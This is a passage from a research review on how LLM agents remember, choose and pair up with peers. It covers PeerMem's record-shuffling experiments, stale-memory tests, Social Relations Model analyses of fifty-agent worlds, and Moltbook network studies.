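Suppose that 24 consultations with C brought an average reward of 0.2, and 3 with E brought an average of 0.1. C scores 0.19 + 0.20 = 0.39 and E scores 0.08 + 0.50 = 0.58, where the second term is the bonus for uncertainty. The routine therefore tries E again despite its lower average. If E still averages 0.1 after 15 consultations, its score falls to 0.34 and the routine returns to C. A saved record thus carries over both an estimate of how useful a peer is and how certain that estimate is. The bonus favours whichever peer the agent knows less about, so it works against a preference for familiar peers.

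The real rule's nine features describe the situation as well as the peer, which makes it harder to say what a record is about. In one of MACE's main tests, all ten agents ran on the same model, and the agents holding the useful passages changed from question to question, so an agent's identifier predicted nothing lasting about it. MACE still beat random selection, and its saved records also helped with questions from another benchmark. Much of what it learned must have been general, such as how much to value an answer that differs from the reader's own, even though the system filed it under individual peers' names.

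### The PeerMem experiment

Chu and colleagues designed their experiment so that an agent's identifier indicates whether it has relevant evidence. Six agents answer questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two passages. Each agent gets one passage. The same two agents, the evidence holders, always get the relevant passages, and the other four get irrelevant ones. The agents don't know who holds what.

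After every agent has given a first answer, the agents consult and revise over three rounds. The consulting agent sees only the peer's answer, which averages three or four words, and not the peer's passage or reasoning. The LinUCB routine can also select the agent itself, which then rereads its own answer.

The first 40 questions built up the records, and 40 new ones tested them. Chu and colleagues started the test with empty records, correct records, or shuffled records, in which each agent's records of its five peers were reassigned to different peers. The routine kept learning in all three conditions. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B each had 12 paired runs, and each pairing compared the conditions on the same arrangement of passages.

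The reward depends on the reader's answer after the consultation. If $s_t$ is the answer's overlap with the reference answer after round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$r_t = \tfrac12\left[(s_t - s_{t-1}) + s_t\right]$$

An agent scores 1 if its answer goes from wrong to right, 0.5 if it stays right, and −0.5 if it goes from right to wrong. Computing these scores requires the correct answer after every revision, which a working help desk would rarely have.

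Chu and colleagues measured the quality of the choices by regret. After each run, they identified the peer that had brought each agent the highest average reward across all conditions. Each time the agent had consulted a different peer, they counted the difference between the two peers' averages towards its regret. The table compares correct records with empty ones, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The percentages of choices are calculated from the study's counts.

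| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in regret | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Share of choices that went to another agent with evidence | 46.2% → 51.1% | 34.6% → 38.7% |
| Change in final answer score, in points out of 100 | −1.26 (−3.15 to +0.62) | +0.23 (−0.57 to +1.04) |

The records modestly changed whom agents consulted, and regret fell in 10 of the 12 Qwen runs and 11 of the 12 Gemma runs. With correct records, a typical Qwen agent spread its choices about as widely as if it had chosen evenly among 4.7 of the six agents, compared with 5.1 with empty records. The strongest concentration on one agent came from the language models' own choices, not the saved records. When Chu and colleagues let the models choose for themselves during the first 40 questions, the equivalent figures were 1.6 for Qwen and just over 1 for Gemma.

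The effect on accuracy is uncertain, and a small benefit would have been hard to detect. With empty records, a Qwen agent without evidence improved its score by 0.055 on average when it read an evidence holder's answer, and by 0.005 when it read another distractor holder's. Agents that held evidence showed a similar gap. If we take these averages at face value, sending five more consultations in every hundred to evidence holders would add about 0.7 points over three rounds, but the interval for Qwen is nearly four points wide. Choosing better peers may also help little when the reader sees three words from a peer and cannot check them.

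The experiment shows that saved records can change an agent's choice of peer. It is much weaker evidence about the language model, because the records sit outside it. The routine that reads the records has no term for liking. It gives two peers with the same features and the same record the same score, whatever their names and however long the agents have worked together.

The experiment doesn't establish excess modelling either. The records helped because they distinguished agents that held evidence from agents that did not, and the task rewards that distinction. To establish an excess as defined earlier, Chu and colleagues would have needed to show that the records also distinguish between peers that should be treated the same way.

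### Deleting, shuffling and transplanting records

If an agent behaves differently after an experimenter deletes its records, the stored experience must have been affecting its behaviour, but the agent may not have had a model of any particular peer. The records may have held general lessons, as they did in MACE's test with moving passages. Empty records also give every peer a large uncertainty bonus, so the agent samples its peers more evenly for a while, whatever the old records contained.

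Shuffling the records is a more specific test, because it keeps all the stored experience and breaks only the link between each record and its peer. For Qwen, average regret was 53.31 with empty records, 53.30 with shuffled ones and 49.35 with correct ones, so almost all the benefit depended on attaching the records to the right peers. Gemma's regret was 27.1 with empty records, 26.7 with shuffled ones and 25.5 with correct ones, but the gap between shuffled and correct could be due to chance.

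The shuffle only partly broke the link between the records and the agents with evidence. In each of the 12 runs, six agents had one record for each of the two evidence holders, for a total of 144 records. The 24 records of evidence holders consulting themselves stayed in place. The other 120 moved to a different peer, but in 23 cases that peer was the other evidence holder. As a result, 47 of the 144 records (32.6 per cent) still pointed to an agent with evidence.

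Those 23 cases are close to the 24 we would expect by chance. Only the four distractor holders have records of both evidence holders that can change places, which gives 96 records over the 12 runs. Each record had a one-in-four chance of landing on the other evidence holder.

Chu and colleagues propose a stricter version that would reset the agents' records of themselves and swap each record of an evidence holder with a record of a distractor holder. This would remove the leftover alignment, but it would make the records systematically wrong instead of uninformative. The gap between correct and shuffled records would then include the time the routine took to correct for misleading records, so the experiment would still need the condition with empty records.

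An experimenter could learn more about how the agent models individuals by swapping only the records of the two evidence holders. Both are worth consulting, and if the records capture only that, the swap should make little difference. If the agent's choices shift noticeably, the records must distinguish two peers of the same class. That would be a sign of excess modelling, though not a very interesting one if the difference came from a few lucky early rewards.

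Copying agent 1's record of agent 4 into agent 2's memory tests whether the record describes agent 4 alone or how agents 1 and 4 work together. If agent 2 chooses as well with the copy as with its own record of agent 4, the record works as a reputation, which any agent could use. If agent 2 chooses worse, the copied record may include something specific to agents 1 and 4, for instance that agent 4 tends to know what agent 1 gets wrong.

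Chu and colleagues did not try this. Abdurahman and colleagues came close when they gave GPT-4o-mini agents profiles written by Qwen3-8B. In Werewolf, those profiles worked better than the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote, so their usefulness did not depend on the acting model having formed the judgements. Alisch and colleagues transplant an agent's entire memory in their fifty-agent worlds, which also moves everything else the agent remembers.

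These operations can reveal a preference only if the agent has some way to express one. In PeerMem, choices must follow the records, because the routine has no other link to a peer's past. The same operations would be more informative with an agent whose language model reads the notes and makes the choice itself. If researchers moved the notes about D to F and the agent still chose D, something other than the notes would have to explain the choice.

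### How long does an outdated record keep its influence?

D may be the best source on billing for a month and then lose access to the billing records. An agent that keeps asking D about billing afterwards is relying on stale memory. The stale-memory test makes such a change at a known moment and measures how long the agent takes to adjust.

Chu and colleagues made this kind of change with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. After 40 questions, they gave the evidence to two agents that had held distractors, and left the saved records as they were. Their planned measure was how much the change in roles altered the benefit of starting with saved records:

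$$(\text{saved} - \text{empty})_{\text{changed}} - (\text{saved} - \text{empty})_{\text{stable}}$$

The planned comparison gave a result of −1.38 points of final answer score, with an interval from −3.50 to +0.73, which leaves open whether outdated records do more harm than valid ones. With changed roles alone, agents that started with saved records scored 1.50 points lower than those that started with empty ones. The interval for that difference, −2.79 to −0.20, excludes zero, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons.

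The agents' choices show little sign of stale memory. While roles were stable, agents with saved records chose the evidence holders 5.4 percentage points more often than agents with empty records did. After the roles changed, they chose the former evidence holders 1.1 points less often (interval for the difference −4.0 to +1.8). They chose themselves 5.0 points more often instead. The reason is unclear, partly because the change also altered which agents had evidence of their own. Averaging over 40 questions could also hide a brief early preference for the former holders, so a test for stale memory should report choices over time.

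Trait profiles delayed agents' adjustment to a changed peer in one of two games. Abdurahman and colleagues switched the scripted opponent's traits after 25 of 50 rounds, for example from cooperative to uncooperative. In Stag Hunt, agents with profiles then recognised the opponent's new level of competence less well than agents without them (F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.71, respectively) and chose the best response less often. For several rounds after a partner stopped cooperating, agents often kept proposing the stag and cited the earlier rounds as the reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with profiles still recognised the new traits better than those without. The instructions may explain some of the delay. They told the model to look for dominant patterns and not to react to isolated events, which helps with an erratic partner but slows the agent down when the partner has really changed.

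In Σ-Mem, the decay factor limits how long old evidence can matter. If a peer that has been right for a very long time starts being wrong every time, its score turns negative after $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$ more tasks, which is 7 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The system also receives every peer's result on every task, so it can detect when a neglected peer has improved, whereas an agent that receives results only from the peers it consults may never detect this.

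Feng and colleagues tested their system on streams of tasks that reversed the usual pattern of peer reliability to different degrees. When 90 per cent of the history supported the reversed pattern, the memory raised the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 46.2 to 71.1 per cent. Without the memory, this model chose the first peer about two-thirds of the time, whichever way reliability had shifted. When half the history supported each pattern, the memory lowered accuracy for four of the five models, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Feng and colleagues argue that the memory faithfully reflected ambiguous evidence.

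A delay alone doesn't show that an agent has relied on a peer for too long. One wrong answer from D could be bad luck, and a sensible agent would wait for more evidence. The experimenter therefore needs to compare the agent with an ideal learner that makes the best use of the same information.

Suppose D has been right 90 per cent of the time over 100 consultations and then drops to 40 per cent, while another peer is reliably right 65 per cent of the time. An agent that goes by D's overall average will stay with D for about 100 more consultations, until that average falls to 65 per cent. A learner that knows D has a 1 in 100 chance of making exactly this drop before each task can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that it has happened, and leave D once that probability passes one half. This takes about five consultations after the drop, on average. Compared with this learner, the first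 agent stays about 95 consultations too long.

That figure depends on how often the ideal learner expects peers to change. If it expected them never to change, it would have no better reason to leave D than the agent that uses the average. The experimenter has to fix this expectation in advance and should also give the agent the same information. Otherwise, the test will penalise the agent for lacking information it was never given.

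An agent can also stay with a peer too long simply because it has trouble with the statistics. Choi and colleagues ran another version of their delegation test in which one peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. In half the runs, Qwen2.5-7B chose the worse peer for most of the last ten questions. It did so in 23.3 per cent of runs when the prompt included the formula for UCB, a simpler relative of LinUCB, and in none when a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to read them.

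Showing agents up-to-date scores for each peer would also improve a stale-memory test. One group would choose from the raw history alone, and another would see the scores as well. If only the first group stayed with D too long, the likely cause would be difficulty calculating the scores from the history. If agents kept choosing D despite seeing the correct scores, the experimenter would need another explanation, and could start by testing whether changing D's name affects their choices.

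## Do agents that choose their own contacts form lasting pairs?

In most experiments so far, researchers decided which agents would meet. Agents that choose for themselves may settle on a few partners, but a count of their conversations doesn't show why. An agent that writes to everyone will have a lot of contact with an agent that everyone writes to, even if there is no special tie between them.

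### Separating a tie from sociability and popularity

In 1984, the psychologists Kenny and La Voie published a method for this problem, the Social Relations Model. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, explain it with a man called Alan who smiles at a woman called Debby in a bar. Alan may smile at everyone, everyone may smile at Debby, or Alan may smile at Debby more than those two habits would lead us to expect. As an equation, the model is

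$$X_{ijt} = \mu + \text{actor}_i + \text{partner}_j + \text{relationship}_{ij} + \text{error}_{ijt}$$

Let $X_{ijt}$ be the number of messages that agent $i$ sends to agent $j$ in week $t$, and $\mu$ the average over all pairs. The actor effect is the difference between the average number of messages $i$ sends to each partner and $\mu$. The partner effect is the difference between the average number $j$ receives from each partner and $\mu$. After subtracting $\mu$ and these two effects from $X_{ijt}$, the relationship effect is the part that stays steady across weeks, and the error is the part that changes from week to week.

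Suppose all six help-desk agents can write to one another, and an agent sends each peer 10 messages a week on average. Agent A averages 2 more than that per peer, and agent D receives an average of 3 more from each peer. We would expect A to send D 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 messages a week. If A averages 21, the relationship effect is +6.

To estimate these effects, we need agents that each deal with several partners. Kenny points out that the model is no use if everyone belongs to only one pair, so we can't apply it to the experiment on risk and compromise described earlier. Simple averages can also mislead. D is the most popular recipient on the help desk, but because D never writes to itself, its own average leaves that recipient out and makes D look less sociable than it is. Programs that fit the model correct for this.

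*Social Relations Model* (Locke, 2016) explains that we can't tell a relationship effect from error with a single measurement. Suppose A's messages to D typically vary by 4 from week to week for no lasting reason. A single week with 21 messages is then only 1.5 times the usual variation above 15, which is unremarkable. The average of five such weeks varies by only $4/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.8$, so a five-week average of 21 is hard to attribute to chance. The basic model also treats the relationship effect as constant. *Tackling Longitudinal Round-Robin Data* (Nestler, Geukes and colleagues, 2017) extends it to judgements that change over time, which would suit a tie that grows.

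Back and Kenny call the relationship component "unique preference" when the behaviour is a choice. This is weaker than the relational preference defined at the start, because it can include practical reasons for contact. If only A handles billing complaints and only D has billing access, A has a practical reason to write to D that no other agent has. That reason still contributes to the relationship effect after A's sociability and D's popularity are subtracted.

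A may also message D more simply because A happened to ask D first and became familiar with it. Measuring the same five weeks more carefully wouldn't reveal this, but restarting the help desk with empty notes would. Suppose we restart it ten times and A's excess messages to D average +1 per run. Then about 1 of the 6 extra messages in the original run is due to the pairing of A and D, and the other 5 are due to how that run happened to unfold.

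### Fifty agents without a task

Alisch and colleagues used restarts of this kind with the fifty agents introduced earlier. They ran one world ten times, for about 700 hours in total. Each run began with empty memories and the same personas and schedule. The runs differed only because the language model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, generates words partly at random, which also shifts the timing of the agents' turns. Agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces. They had no goals or assigned partners.

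No task requires these agents to tell their peers apart, so anything they store about a particular peer counts as excess. These worlds are therefore better evidence of whom agents choose than of how much they model their peers.

The researchers count two agents as in contact during an hour if one messages or mentions the other, or reads something the other wrote. They call a pair a "sustained dyad" after seven consecutive hours of contact. Of the pairs in contact that were not yet sustained dyads, 56.5 per cent lost contact each hour and 4.2 per cent became sustained dyads. Pairs that lost contact rarely resumed it, at a rate of 1.4 per cent an hour. By the end of the 56 hours that the researchers compared across worlds, about 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or 6.6 per cent, had become sustained dyads. An agent had 3.2 such partners on average, and 58 per cent of its sustained contact was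 with one of them.

A pair in "sustained" contact, past the seven-hour threshold, had an 81.4 per cent chance of still being in contact an hour later. If that chance stayed constant, the unbroken contact would last between four and five more hours on average. The researchers tried thresholds from four to ten hours, and the rates changed smoothly, so seven hours does not seem to mark a natural boundary between acquaintances and closer pairs.

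The longer a pair had been in contact, the more likely it was to continue, until the chance levelled off near 90 per cent. This could be because contact strengthens a pair, and Alisch and colleagues describe the pairs as emerging through reinforcement. But the same curve can arise if each pair's chance of continuing stays fixed. Suppose nine pairs in ten always have a 40 per cent chance of continuing for another hour, and the tenth always has a 90 per cent chance. After one hour of contact, the average chance is 45 per cent. By the seventh hour, almost all the pairs with a 40 per cent chance have stopped, and the average among those left is 87 per cent.

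### Do the same pairs form again?

Some pairs became sustained dyads in several of the ten worlds. To judge whether this is surprising, we need a null model, a calculation of what the data would look like if no pair had a special tie. The simplest gives every pair the same 6.6 per cent chance in each world, but it ignores that some agents have more partners than others. In a network with 81 dyads, two agents with six partners each would pair up by chance in roughly one world in five, and two agents with two partners each in about one in forty. The chance of pairing up in at least four of ten worlds is then roughly one in six for the agents with six partners and less than one in 10,000 for those with two.

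A degree-preserving null model controls for each agent's number of partners, called its degree. It picks two pairs at random, say A–B and C–D, and swaps their members to make A–D and C–B. The swap changes who these agents are paired with, but not how many partners each has. Repeating it many times scrambles the pairings across the network. Alisch and colleagues made 400 scrambled versions of each world's network and counted how often the same pairs came up across worlds.

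| Worlds in which the pair became a sustained dyad | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected with each agent's degree kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

There were 23 pairs in four or more worlds, compared with 3.5 expected under the simple model. Much of the difference arises because some agents have more partners than others. Keeping each agent's number of partners fixed raises the expected number to 12.2. The observed number is still 1.9 times that, and the number of pairs in five or more worlds is 2.7 times the expected number. Fewer than 1 in 400 scrambled versions produced as many as 23 pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The excess in four or more worlds also appeared at every threshold from five to ten hours of contact,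 but not at four hours.

However, the recurrence that the degree-preserving model does not explain covers only around 6 per cent of the 806 sustained dyads across the ten worlds. Pairs that recurred in four or more worlds account for 101 of these dyads, compared with about 51 under the model. Another 370 pairs lasted in only one world.

Recurrence above the null model could also arise without any tie between individuals. The null model preserves how many partners each agent has but not which kinds of agent pair up. If agents with many partners tended to pair with one another, for instance, the same few would keep meeting more often than under the null. Agents might also choose partners by type. An agent whose persona loves gardening might seek out any gardener, and if the world contained only one other, the two would keep meeting.

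The personality data offer little support for that explanation. Differences between two agents' questionnaire results did not predict whether they would form a lasting pair. Agents with similar persona texts did so slightly more often, but the trend was weak. By contrast, in studies where agents choose from a list of described candidates, they strongly favour partners who resemble them. But types may also match because they differ, as with a talker and a listener.

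### Does it happen with other models and personas?

Pairs recurred more often than the null model predicted only in the reference configuration (this language model with these personas). Alisch and colleagues also ran ten worlds with the same personas on Llama 4 Scout. These agents were at least as selective, with 2.6 sustained partners each. Eleven pairs recurred in three or more worlds, compared with 21.4 expected under the null model, and none recurred in four or more, compared with 1.9 expected. An effect as large as in the reference worlds should have produced about 3.7 pairs that recurred in four or more.

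Three other sets of personas, with five worlds each, also showed no excess of recurring pairs. Five worlds are too few for a firm conclusion, because the researchers could not reliably detect the effect in random sets of five reference worlds. But those random sets still averaged more recurring pairs than expected, while the three other persona sets produced fewer than expected. In one persona set, 29 pairs recurred in three or more worlds, against 41.6 expected.

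Finding fewer recurring pairs than expected is a little odd, because agents without special ties should form about the expected number. One possible explanation is that agents with many partners mostly paired with agents that had few, a pattern the scrambling would undo. The same kind of mismatch could raise the count in the reference worlds. A stricter null model would also preserve how often busy agents pair with other busy agents.

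Some configurations hardly formed selective pairs. In a single world run on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average agent had sustained contact with 39 of its 49 possible partners, and its most frequent partner received only 5 per cent of that contact. A loose definition of contact may partly explain this, since an agent that reads the public feed every hour can count as in contact with most of those who post there.

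Other researchers can't yet rerun these worlds because the team's company, Prior Computers, has not released the software that runs them. The team offers its analysis scripts and derived data on request, so others could check the null models, but they would have to build a new platform to test whether the pairs form again.

### What the first conversation predicts

Whether a pair lasts may depend partly on how its first conversation goes. Alisch and colleagues measured what agents expressed in their messages during the first two hours of contact, using 11 emotion scores and 241 trait scores. To compute the scores, they fed each message to two other language models and applied linear probes to those models' internal states. The scores therefore describe an agent's text as another model processes it, not what the agent itself represented about its partner.

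For each agent, the researchers subtracted the population's average scores, leaving a list of deviations $d$. Two agents are aligned to the extent that their deviations point the same way:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A \rVert\, \lVert d_B \rVert}$$

Two agents that are both unusually loving and unusually calm have an alignment near 1, however strong or faint those tendencies are. The researchers measured strength separately, by how far both agents were from the average. Aligned pairs in which both agents were far from average became sustained dyads at 1.24 times the usual hourly rate for emotions and 1.30 times for traits. Among misaligned pairs, the lowest rates were 0.69 times the usual rate for emotions and 0.59 times for traits.

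This could happen without the two agents having compatible characters. If one agent announces good news and the other congratulates it, both will score as happy because of the subject. Once the researchers accounted for two agents' first contact, the alignment of their average expression over the whole run predicted nothing further. So whether a pair lasts seems to depend more on how the first conversation went than on how the two agents usually write, which fits the large number of pairs that lasted in only one world.

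Pairs that talked a lot at first tended to keep talking, and the amount of early talk was a better predictor of which pairs lasted than its tone was. The researchers trained forecasts on nine worlds and tested them on the tenth. They scored each forecast by the chance that it would rank a pair that lasted above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. A forecast based on expression in the first two hours of contact scored 0.65, and one based on the similarity of the two persona texts scored 0.55. A forecast based on how much and how evenly the pair talked in those two hours, and how active both agents had been beforehand, scored 0.75. Adding expression to the amount and balance of talk improved the score by only 0.001.

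### Moving a memory into another agent

Transplanting memories or personas between agents tests more directly what ties two agents together. Alisch and colleagues first tried this on copies of agents outside the running worlds. They gave twenty ordinary agents the memory of one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. In a reverse test, they combined the authoritarian persona with the ordinary agents' memories. On a battery of personality tests, either transplant moved an agent about 60 per cent of the way from its old profile to the donor's. All twenty cases used the same extreme donor, and a milder one might have less influence.

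The transplants in a running world give more evidence about peers. Two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, had Mary and Lakesha, respectively, as sustained partners. The researchers swapped Leonard's and Jacquelynn's memories and conversation histories but left each account's name, persona and list of followed accounts in place. They then ran the world for another 24 hours and compared it with a copy without the swap.

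After the exchange gave Jacquelynn's account Leonard's memory, the account's messaging largely followed that memory. It sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, 37 per cent of them to Leonard's former sustained partners and 10 per cent to Lakesha. In the unchanged copy, the account sent 53 such messages, all to Lakesha.

By contrast, Leonard's account, now with Jacquelynn's memory, still followed Mary, so it kept receiving Mary's posts. It answered them with 272 messages, all to Mary. In this case, the platform's settings kept the contact going even though the account no longer had Leonard's memory.

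Mary's behaviour changed even though nobody had altered Mary. In the unchanged copy, Mary addressed Leonard's account 574 times. After the exchange, Mary never addressed that account, despite receiving 272 messages from it, but sent 30 messages to Jacquelynn's account, which now carried Leonard's memory. Mary was therefore not choosing by name alone or simply answering whoever wrote most.

Mary may have recognised something in what Leonard's memory led the other account to say. But Leonard had written to Mary in public posts, while after the exchange that account used private messages, as Jacquelynn had. If Mary mainly answered public posts, this change alone could explain the silence. The 30 messages are also few compared with 574, so most of this contact ended instead of moving to the other account.

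Across four such exchanges of memory and conversation history, between only two pairs of agents, an account's circle of partners moved on average about a third of the way towards the donor's. The most active donor's circle also consisted of the world's busiest public posters, so some of the movement may just be towards very active accounts. Still, the exchange did more than shuffling PeerMem's records could, because it transferred an agent's memories of its own conversations and not only its scores for peers.

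### Compatibility, history or habit

Every run begins with empty memories, so attachment from an earlier run can't explain why pairs re-form after a restart. If ties between individuals explain the 1.9-fold excess, they must come from something the agents have at the start of each run, such as personas that lead them to talk to each other. This kind of compatibility would make the pairing partly predictable before the agents meet.

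Features of the world could also favour the same pairs. All ten runs share a starting schedule, so two agents that wake at about the same time might find each other's first posts in every run. The agents' names also stay the same, and a language model may be more likely to contact agents with certain names. The researchers could check both explanations by giving the same fifty personas new names and starting times and looking for the same pairs.

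An attachment that grew out of shared history would be hard to see in this analysis, because a pair that formed one in one world might not do so in the next. The 370 pairs that lasted in only one world could include many such attachments or none. For a better comparison, an experimenter could use saved states to take the same two agents from a world where they had become a sustained dyad and from a world where they had not, then place both versions of the pair in identical surroundings. Their personas would be the same, so any difference in how often they sought each other out would have to come from their histories. That difference could still reflect useful or familiar information rather than a preference for each other.

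Much of the contact may require neither compatibility nor attachment. Each message creates a notification that wakes its recipient, so two agents that tend to answer whatever arrives can exchange messages for hours without storing anything about each other. Agents returned 82 per cent of direct-message ties, which is consistent with this habit. Reading also counts as contact, so an agent that checks the same busy poster's feed once an hour can form a sustained dyad with that poster, even if the poster never notices.

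Mary's refusal to answer 272 messages shows that agents don't reply to everything. To find out how much the loop of notifications and replies contributes to lasting pairs, researchers could hold back notifications between two agents for a few hours and record whom each contacts first. They could also count only the contacts an agent starts without a new message or post from the other. If most lasting pairs disappeared from that count, it would mean the agents were continuing conversations more than choosing companions.

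A shared task would probably also change this pattern. Alisch and colleagues think that networks may shrink to a few pairs only in worlds without goals, and expect broader networks where work requires many partners.

### Lasting pairs on Moltbook

Moltbook is a public social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents post in topical forums and comment on one another's posts. It is far larger than the fifty-agent worlds, but it has run only once, and researchers didn't design the agents.

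In *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of relationships in 4,434 posts and 50,338 comments from the first eleven days of a community of AI agents. They looked for affectionate language, claims to share the poster's experience, and requests for the poster to reply, such as "Could you reply with what changed after your update?" "Parasocial" originally described the one-sided closeness that audiences feel towards performers. The researchers apply it only to wording and do not claim that the agents feel attached.

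Requests for a reply are the most directly relevant to lasting pairs. When a thread contained one, the poster and at least one commenter were more likely to have another two-way exchange. The odds were 2.2 times higher with the researchers' main labelling method, in which a language model labels similar threads in batches, and 2.8 times higher with a simpler use of the same model. Both figures are adjusted for thread size, text length and forum.

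The result is less certain when individual pairs are the unit of analysis. Over 28,650 pairs, the main method gave an odds ratio of 1.67, but this was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between threads by the same author (p = 0.061). The simpler method gave a ratio of 2.01, which remained significant after that correction. A third method, based on keywords, gave 0.58, which would mean that pairs were less likely to continue after a request. It found requests in 76 per cent of threads, while the two language-model methods found them in 13 and 16 per cent. An expert's labels for 200 threads agreed better with the main method than with the keywords, so the keyword result deserves less weight, but the answer depends on what counts as a request.

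A more basic problem is that the analysis doesn't separate ties to particular peers from general sociability. An agent that ends every comment with a question and answers every reply will produce many requests for replies and many repeated exchanges, even if it treats all its peers alike. The language model also labelled whole threads rather than single comments, so the pair that met again may not be the pair in which one agent asked the other for a reply. It would help to check whether the same agent meets peers again more often when it has asked them for a reply than when it hasn't.

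The researchers shuffled labels among threads in the same forum, which tests whether the link between requests and later exchanges could be due to chance. A degree-preserving test would instead shuffle who commented on whom, while keeping the number of comments each account wrote and received the same. It would show how many repeated pairs to expect from activity alone.

A very active agent could have many repeated contacts without favouring any peer. Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, collected 1,540,238 comments by 39,924 Moltbook accounts. The median account had written one comment, and the busiest had written 120,969, about 8 per cent of the total. If the busiest account had spread its comments evenly over all the others, it would have contacted each one about three times, and a count of repeated contacts would have included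 tens of thousands of "lasting" ties.

Sodano and colleagues map the whole network but don't test whether particular pairs return to each other. Their map suggests that two-way ties are uncommon. It has an arrow from each commenter to the author of the post, and only 33.5 per cent of accounts belong to the largest group in which every account can reach every other by following the arrows. Most of the rest are alone or in tiny groups. Two accounts that comment on each other's posts always belong to the same group, so few accounts outside the largest one can have a partner of this kind. But the map leaves out replies between commenters, so agents that mainly talked under other agents' posts would look more isolated than they were.

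A densely connected core of 343 accounts, 0.9 per cent of the total, provides much of the network's structure. Lasting pairs would be easiest to find there, but high activity also produces the most repeated contact there. Kenny's model could in principle separate lasting pairs from contact that is due to activity, although Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, asks for graded measurements rather than a yes or no. Comment counts come closer to this than a list of who is connected. For ties that are either present or absent, *Multilevel modelling of double-sampled clustered social networks* (2026) applies the model to an unobserved tendency to form a tie.

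### People behind the accounts

The owner of a Moltbook agent can write its instructions and decide how often it runs, even if no person types any comments. How much owners steer the accounts is unknown, but studies usually treat Moltbook as a society of agents without people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents and no human users in the interaction loop. Sodano and colleagues also assume no direct human participation.

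This uncertainty affects findings about pairs more than most others. An owner might tell an agent to support a friend's agent, or to answer everyone who replies. One person might also run two accounts that promote each other. Such a pair would look devoted and would probably pass a degree-preserving test, because the tie is specific to two accounts, but it would reflect the owner's preference or instructions rather than a preference the agent had developed.

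Sodano and colleagues suggest that the differences in activity they found may have emerged from interaction rather than from training or instructions. But an account with 120,969 comments might equally be running on a schedule its owner set. Abolhasani and colleagues acknowledge that differences in prompts could affect both the agents' wording and how others respond, but their data don't include the prompts. With the prompts and a record of which accounts share an owner, a researcher could remove the pairs that somebody had arranged and test whether the remaining pairs still meet more often than their activity predicts.

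## Do agents favour a partner when all candidates are equally useful?

Two agents may keep meeting because each is useful to the other, even if no owner paired them. To rule out this explanation, a researcher can offer an agent several equally useful candidates and record which one it chooses, although making the candidates equal is difficult.

### A known peer is a safer choice

Suppose D has checked 50 refunds for the help-desk agent and got 40 right. A new agent, G, is described as 80 per cent reliable. On average, each should be right four times in five, so if the help-desk agent always picks D, it might seem to prefer D.

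But the agent knows much more about D than about G. In the standard calculation, an agent that starts with no other information and sees a success rate of $m$ over $n$ tasks is left with an uncertainty about the true rate of

$$\text{sd} = \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+1}}$$

The uncertainty for D is 0.056, so D's true rate probably lies between about 70 and 90 per cent. For G, the uncertainty depends on how much weight the agent gives the description. If the agent treats it like a record of four successes in five tasks, the uncertainty is 0.163, nearly three times as large as D's.

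| | D (40 of 50) | G (like 4 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the next refund right | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the true rate is below 60% | 0.1% | 13% |
| Chance of getting five or fewer right in a batch of ten | 5% | 13% |
| Chance of getting all ten right | 13% | 29% |

The uncertainty makes no difference for a single refund. It matters when the agent hands over a whole batch, because G is more likely than D to do very badly and also more likely to do perfectly. A cautious agent, which minds a bad batch more than it values a perfect one, should pick D even if it has no attachment to D.

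If the agent has hundreds of refunds ahead of it, the same uncertainty is a reason to try G. If it could learn G's true rate and then keep the better peer, it would get about 87 per cent of later refunds right on average, treating D's rate as exactly 80 per cent. PeerMem's selection routine includes an uncertainty bonus for this reason. The rational choice therefore depends on how many tasks remain and how much harm a bad batch does, and a researcher who doesn't specify these can't interpret the agent's choice.

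The agent may also doubt the description. If it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that G is really right only half the time, G's expected rate falls to 74 per cent. D is then the better choice even for one refund.

The researcher therefore has to match the agent's evidence about each peer, as well as the peers' average accuracy. One way is to have the agent work with each peer on 50 refunds, scripted so that each peer gets 40 right. The mistakes should be equally costly and come at similar times, because a peer whose ten mistakes all came last week seems to be getting worse. The agent should also know how many refunds are left. This design also matches the peers on familiarity, since G is no longer a stranger.

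To check the matching, researchers could ask the agent beforehand how many of the next ten refunds it expects each peer to get right, and how sure it is. If its answers differ between peers, the matching has failed. Identical answers would be weaker evidence that the matching had worked, because a language model's choices don't always match its stated estimates.

### Choosing by personality

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave a "host" agent a task and had it choose one partner from six. They simply told the agent that all six had the same underlying model, capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality and working style. Every agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

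Five of the candidates were each high in one of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The sixth was average in all of them. Each description contained one strength and one drawback. The software shuffled the candidates' names and order in every trial, and a check showed no sign that order affected the choice.

In 150 trials, hosts with no personality of their own chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times. They never chose the other three. Their choices depended heavily on the task. Hosts chose the open candidate for every creative task, and the conscientious one for about 97 per cent of planning and problem-solving tasks. For analytical tasks they chose the neurotic candidate 37 per cent of the time, usually because it would double-check the work.

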